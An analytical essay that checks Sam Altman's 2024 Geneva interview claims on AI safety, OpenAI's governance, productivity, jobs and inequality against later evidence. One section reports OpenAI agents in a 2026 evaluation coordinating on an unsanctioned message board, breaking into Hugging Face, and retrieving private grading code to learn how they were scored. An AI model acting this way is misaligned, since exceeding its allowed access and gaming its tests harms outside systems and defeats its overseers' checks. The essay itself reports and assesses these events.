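OpenAI seems to agree. In the summer of 2026 its staff were trying to find out why its own models had caused security breaches. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability company that Anthropic had backed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. In November Goodfire agreed to place researchers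 inside OpenAI to analyse models during training.

Altman's admission is still true. Researchers can now explain some things about large models that they couldn't in May 2024, but no developer can explain most of what its best model does.

### "Safe and robust" after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had run commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

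The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to call this a simple accident. Axios quotes one agent as noting that the attack was outside the intended scope and then writing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A person might reason the same way under pressure from colleagues, so in this respect Altman's comparison with people is better than it looked. But the likeness is not reassuring, because hundreds of agents can act on the same reasoning at once. The incident also produced so much evidence that the outside investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

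More testing before release would not have prevented the break-in. It happened during development, long before outsiders usually test a finished model, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that outsiders need the same access as employees to examine training, internal use and the company's own monitoring. Apollo would benefit commercially from such access, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

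On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert the company's controls. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but complained that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

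METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is less direct evidence because it concerns a rival's models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A good safety record can come from limited ability, and such a record will not last as models improve. Altman did not allow for this in his argument in Geneva.

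Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ordinary use of ChatGPT in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack, which it calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for young users. These are allegations, but Altman's claim was about what people generally believed, and lawsuits by that many states are evidence that fewer people believe it now.

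His claim was partly right. In May 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using OpenAI's models, mostly for harmless purposes, and the models followed instructions far better than many researchers had expected at the time of GPT-3. But Altman was wrong to treat this as an answer to Thompson, who had asked about more powerful models. A chatbot's record was of little use in predicting what large groups of agents would do two years later.

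Altman has since moved much closer to Thompson's position. In an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called the break-in OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. He also said the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that it follows people's intentions and that they can monitor and control it. Earlier that month, he had told Axios (2026) that progress would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training to improve its safeguards.

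A company can make such a case with tests and monitoring, without relying on interpretability, so Altman has not accepted that OpenAI must understand its models before it releases them. He has also kept his old argument from experience. In the same Axios interview, he called the models "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and said that things had "gone better than people thought" so far.

### Safety spending and the safety teams

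Earlier that day, on the same stage, Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, had proposed that companies spend a million dollars on safety for every million they spend on making their models more powerful. When Thompson asked Altman about this proposal, Altman replied, "I don't know what that means." He argued that much of the work on a model like GPT-4 makes it both more useful and safer, because users want it to do what they ask without causing harm. He compared this to designing an aircraft, which has to reach its destination and not crash on the way.

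Altman had a point that safety work is hard to account for separately. A company could satisfy Harris's rule by relabelling work it was doing anyway, such as training a model to follow instructions. But Altman conceded that some aircraft work is clearly for safety, and the same is true of AI. OpenAI itself had treated safety work as separate when it promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. A rule that counted only such work would be narrower than Harris's but much easier to check.

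Altman relied on the same idea when Thompson asked about the departures of Sutskever and Leike. He said that moving the Superalignment staff closer to the teams doing other research would be "a very positive development". Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left anyway. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August 2024 the departures included Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and five others. One of the five was Schulman, who had taken over the team's research in May. Miles Brundage, who led a team working on policies for advanced AI, left in October, according to Meyer's (2024) *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

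OpenAI reorganised again in September 2024, setting up a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that by early 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety work back into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

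The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told the technology news site TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cyber, biological and other risks all reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. But it did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handled the separate risks, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), so the disagreement is largely about what to call the new arrangement.

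Altman made a reasonable case for this in Geneva. People who work next to the engineers can spot problems early, whereas others can more easily ignore a separate team's warnings. TNW also notes that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so someone at the company could still slow development. But no single team now has overall responsibility, and outsiders have a harder time knowing whom to hold to account.

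In October 2026 OpenAI fired three of its remaining safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and they publicly accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

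Altman's forecast for the reorganisation was wrong. Within three months, OpenAI had lost many of the people the change was supposed to help, including the person it had put in charge. The company has continued to publish safety research, and closer contact with other teams may have improved some of it.

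## OpenAI's governance and AI's effect on jobs and inequality

In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was working out how people across much of the world could elect a "new governance board". He added that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why the people building AI got to decide what happened to him. Thompson, who worked at the magazine then, read the quotation back to him in Geneva. Altman said he still believed "something like that" would be good to do, but declined to say more.

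It was never clear what this board would govern. Thompson took it to be a board of the company, while Louise Liebeskind, in her 2023 New Atlantis essay *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, took it to be a board for AI in general. Liebeskind doubted that it could work at all, because democratic deliberation is slow and people can't deliberate well about a technology they haven't yet seen. By then Altman was already describing a different approach, which wouldn't require an election. He told ABC News that governments and trusted international institutions could write a document on what AI should and shouldn't do, which developers would then follow.

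### Who controls OpenAI

Two days before the interview, Altman had joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which reviewed his own projects but could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that he left in September 2024. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chairman, and the members also included D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman kept his seat on the full board.

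OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and from 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to end that control. It dropped the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the structure that took effect in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

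Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that it is not the only party with that right. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's initial stake as 26%, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors.

The public elects none of these people. The Foundation's directors fill vacancies on their own board. When the new structure took effect, all of them except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they oversaw, and Altman was on both boards. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that when Elon Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court in May 2026 whether he could fire himself, Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

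The public's closest thing to a representative is the attorney general of Delaware. Under state law she acts for the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. Only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her. Still, she and her Californian counterpart won real concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

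Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face break-in.

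The coalition also complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, which it had promised to do within a year. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joins the committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. The appointment is useful because Christiano can judge technical evidence for himself and has no duty to the company's shareholders.

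The committee is much stronger than the one Altman described in Geneva. But OpenAI redesigned its whole structure in 2025 without giving the wider world a vote, so it did not fulfill his stated intention.

### What the board knew about ChatGPT

Toner said on the podcast that the directors were not told in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman told Thompson that he disagreed "respectfully, but very significantly" with her recollection. He said that OpenAI had considered ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", that the model behind it had already been available for about eight months, and that the company had talked a lot with the board about a release plan.

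None of this contradicts Toner. Directors can discuss a release plan and still not know that a product is about to come out.

Toner repeated the charge in sworn video testimony that jurors saw in May 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis, unlike Toner, has close ties to Musk, so her evidence deserves some caution. She works for one of his companies and has four children with him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

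Other witnesses questioned Altman's honesty more broadly. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said he was deceptive at times, though she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Altman denied that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The Mendocino Voice's account of his testimony does not include a response about the ChatGPT launch.

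An advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict does not show that Altman was right to dispute Toner's account, because the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. His claim that her account was wrong did not hold up, because two directors contradicted him under oath.

### Asking the public, the UN and the G7

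Late in the interview, Thompson raised another of Altman's ideas, a future in which everyone on Earth tells an AI their preferences and the AI helps make collective decisions. Altman said it would be "a great project for the UN" to start discussing how to collect humanity's preferences for AI, including its default behaviour and how far users could change it. He called the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, a first step.

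OpenAI has since tried a small version of this. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

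The 80% figure is weak evidence of public consent to the rules. Participants reviewed only answers to prompts that OpenAI had chosen, not the Model Spec itself, and they all had to read English. The model that applied the Spec had also been trained on data about human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits and says it did not check its final proposals with the participants. The study was serious opinion research, but the participants had no power to overrule the people in charge, as an electorate does.

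In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI and advise governments. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together with companies and other groups. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the AI for Good summit. Neither the panel nor the dialogue is meant to ask ordinary people how models should behave, so OpenAI's survey is still closer to what Altman suggested.

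At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, Altman told leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). He wanted an "international forum" where countries could agree on limits for AI, Newsday (2026) reported. He also said that technologists had no "special wisdom about humanity" and that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026). He still held that AI companies should not decide alone, but he was appealing to a smaller group than in 2016. Back then he wanted representatives from much of the world, and the "free world" presumably leaves out China, among others.

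His view of the timing changed more. In Geneva he said it was too early to write rules for an economy with AGI, because nobody yet knew how society and the technology would change together. He said governments should debate such rules but concentrate on nearer problems, such as elections. In Évian he expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two. The two positions are compatible if the technology advanced faster than he had expected. Even so, his advice to learn from experience first is risky, because international agreements usually take years.

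### Productivity

Altman told Thompson that higher productivity would be the first clearly detectable benefit of AI, and that software developers were already the best example. He could have cited *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023), in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 56% faster than those without it. But the task was small and self-contained, and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

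Better evidence came later from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025), which combined three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed by 26%, although the confidence interval was wide, at roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

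METR got the opposite result in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains.

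The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, mostly among people who knew their code less well, while METR timed experts who had little to learn from an assistant. The tools also improved. When METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, it estimated in February 2026 that returning participants worked 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers refused to do some tasks without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where it helped most.

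Altman's claim about developers turned out to be correct, although he was more confident in 2024 than the evidence justified. It is less clear how far the same pattern has spread to other occupations.

### Jobs

Altman said he was "not a believer that there won't be any jobs", because people always find new things to do. The most worrying evidence concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age and occupation, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate work rather than to assist with it.

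The comparison removes shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general slump in technology companies can't easily explain the result. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic may have cut junior posts first, an effect the comparison wouldn't remove.

Other researchers found much smaller effects. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of occupations in the American economy was changing only slightly faster than it had during earlier technological shifts, such as the arrival of the internet. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found essentially no effect on either, and could rule out average changes larger than 1%.

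These results don't necessarily conflict. Young workers are a small part of the workforce, so an average can stay flat while it becomes harder for them to get a first job. A March 2026 Anthropic study fits this explanation. Anthropic's economists found no general rise in unemployment among exposed American workers, but tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

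This evidence doesn't show that work is running out, but it also doesn't test what happens when AI can do most jobs, so we don't yet know whether Altman's forecast is right. He was too relaxed about the transition, though, because new kinds of work may appear too late or in the wrong place for the people who lose their jobs.

### Rich and poor

When Thompson asked about inequality, he referred to research that the technology writer Azeem Azhar had cited on the same stage that morning. The call-centre study was almost certainly *Generative AI at Work* (2023) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They studied 5,179 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't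 have it yet.

Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and the least skilled improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely gained, probably because the assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations and spread their methods to the others. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

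Altman went beyond the study's findings when he said that AI "does more to help the poorest people than the richest people". The researchers measured a gap in skill within one occupation. They didn't study who kept the money from the extra output. A tool that makes experience less valuable may also hold down experienced workers' pay.

An experiment in Kenya had a very different result. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser over WhatsApp. The adviser made no difference on average. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Running a failing shop requires judging which advice to follow, which AI doesn't do for the owner, whereas a call-centre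 assistant is used for the same few problems again and again.

While announcing discounts for nonprofits, Altman gave the example of the International Rescue Committee, which used OpenAI's tools to support teachers and pupils in crisis zones. He said he didn't think the broader gains in prosperity would need "any special intervention", although the discounts are a small intervention.

People in richer countries use AI far more than people in poorer ones. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude use in Singapore was 4.6 times the level expected from the country's working-age population, while use in Nigeria was a fifth of the expected level. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, and that the gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months.

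OpenAI's figures look more hopeful. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Fast growth from a low base can still leave a country further behind. If use rises from 1% to 4% in one country and from 20% to 25% in another, it has quadrupled in the first, but the gap has grown from 19 to 21 percentage points.

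AI use is also a poor measure of benefit, because a free chatbot may help someone without a doctor or tutor nearby more than someone who has both. It will take years of income data to settle whether Altman's forecast was right, but the early evidence from comparing countries is mostly against it.

### The social contract

Altman expected AI to require "some change" to the social contract, such as larger safety nets, but over a long period rather than in the next year or two. He had been much bolder in his 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, where he predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero and proposed an American Equity Fund. The government would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and distribute the proceeds to every adult.

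He had also helped fund an experiment with cash payments, whose results appeared two months after the interview. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) followed 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week than those who received $50. The payments didn't lead people to give up work or noticeably help them get better jobs. We can learn little from the experiment about an economy in which AI has made jobs scarce, because recipients could still find work if they wanted it.

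In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper proposes creating a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and shifting taxes from labour toward capital. It also suggests trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and safety nets that expand automatically when measures of disruption pass a set level. Altman told Axios at the time that superintelligence was so close that America needed a new social contract on the scale of the New Deal of the 1930s.

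This departs from what he said in Geneva two years earlier, when he thought it would be "really bad" to design a new social contract all at once and put the change in the distant future. The automatic safety nets partly keep his preference for responding to events, since they would grow only if the disruption came. The wealth fund is close to his 2021 proposal, which makes the Geneva interview look like the exception. Laws may still change as slowly as he forecast, but he no longer seems to believe that forecast.

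The 2026 paper sets no tax rates and leaves open how much AI companies would pay into the fund. OpenAI already has one way of sharing its gains, the Foundation's stake in the company, which was worth about $200 billion by May 2026. Altman testified that the Foundation was funding research on diseases such as Alzheimer's and work to help society cope with AI. The Foundation's directors decide where that money goes.
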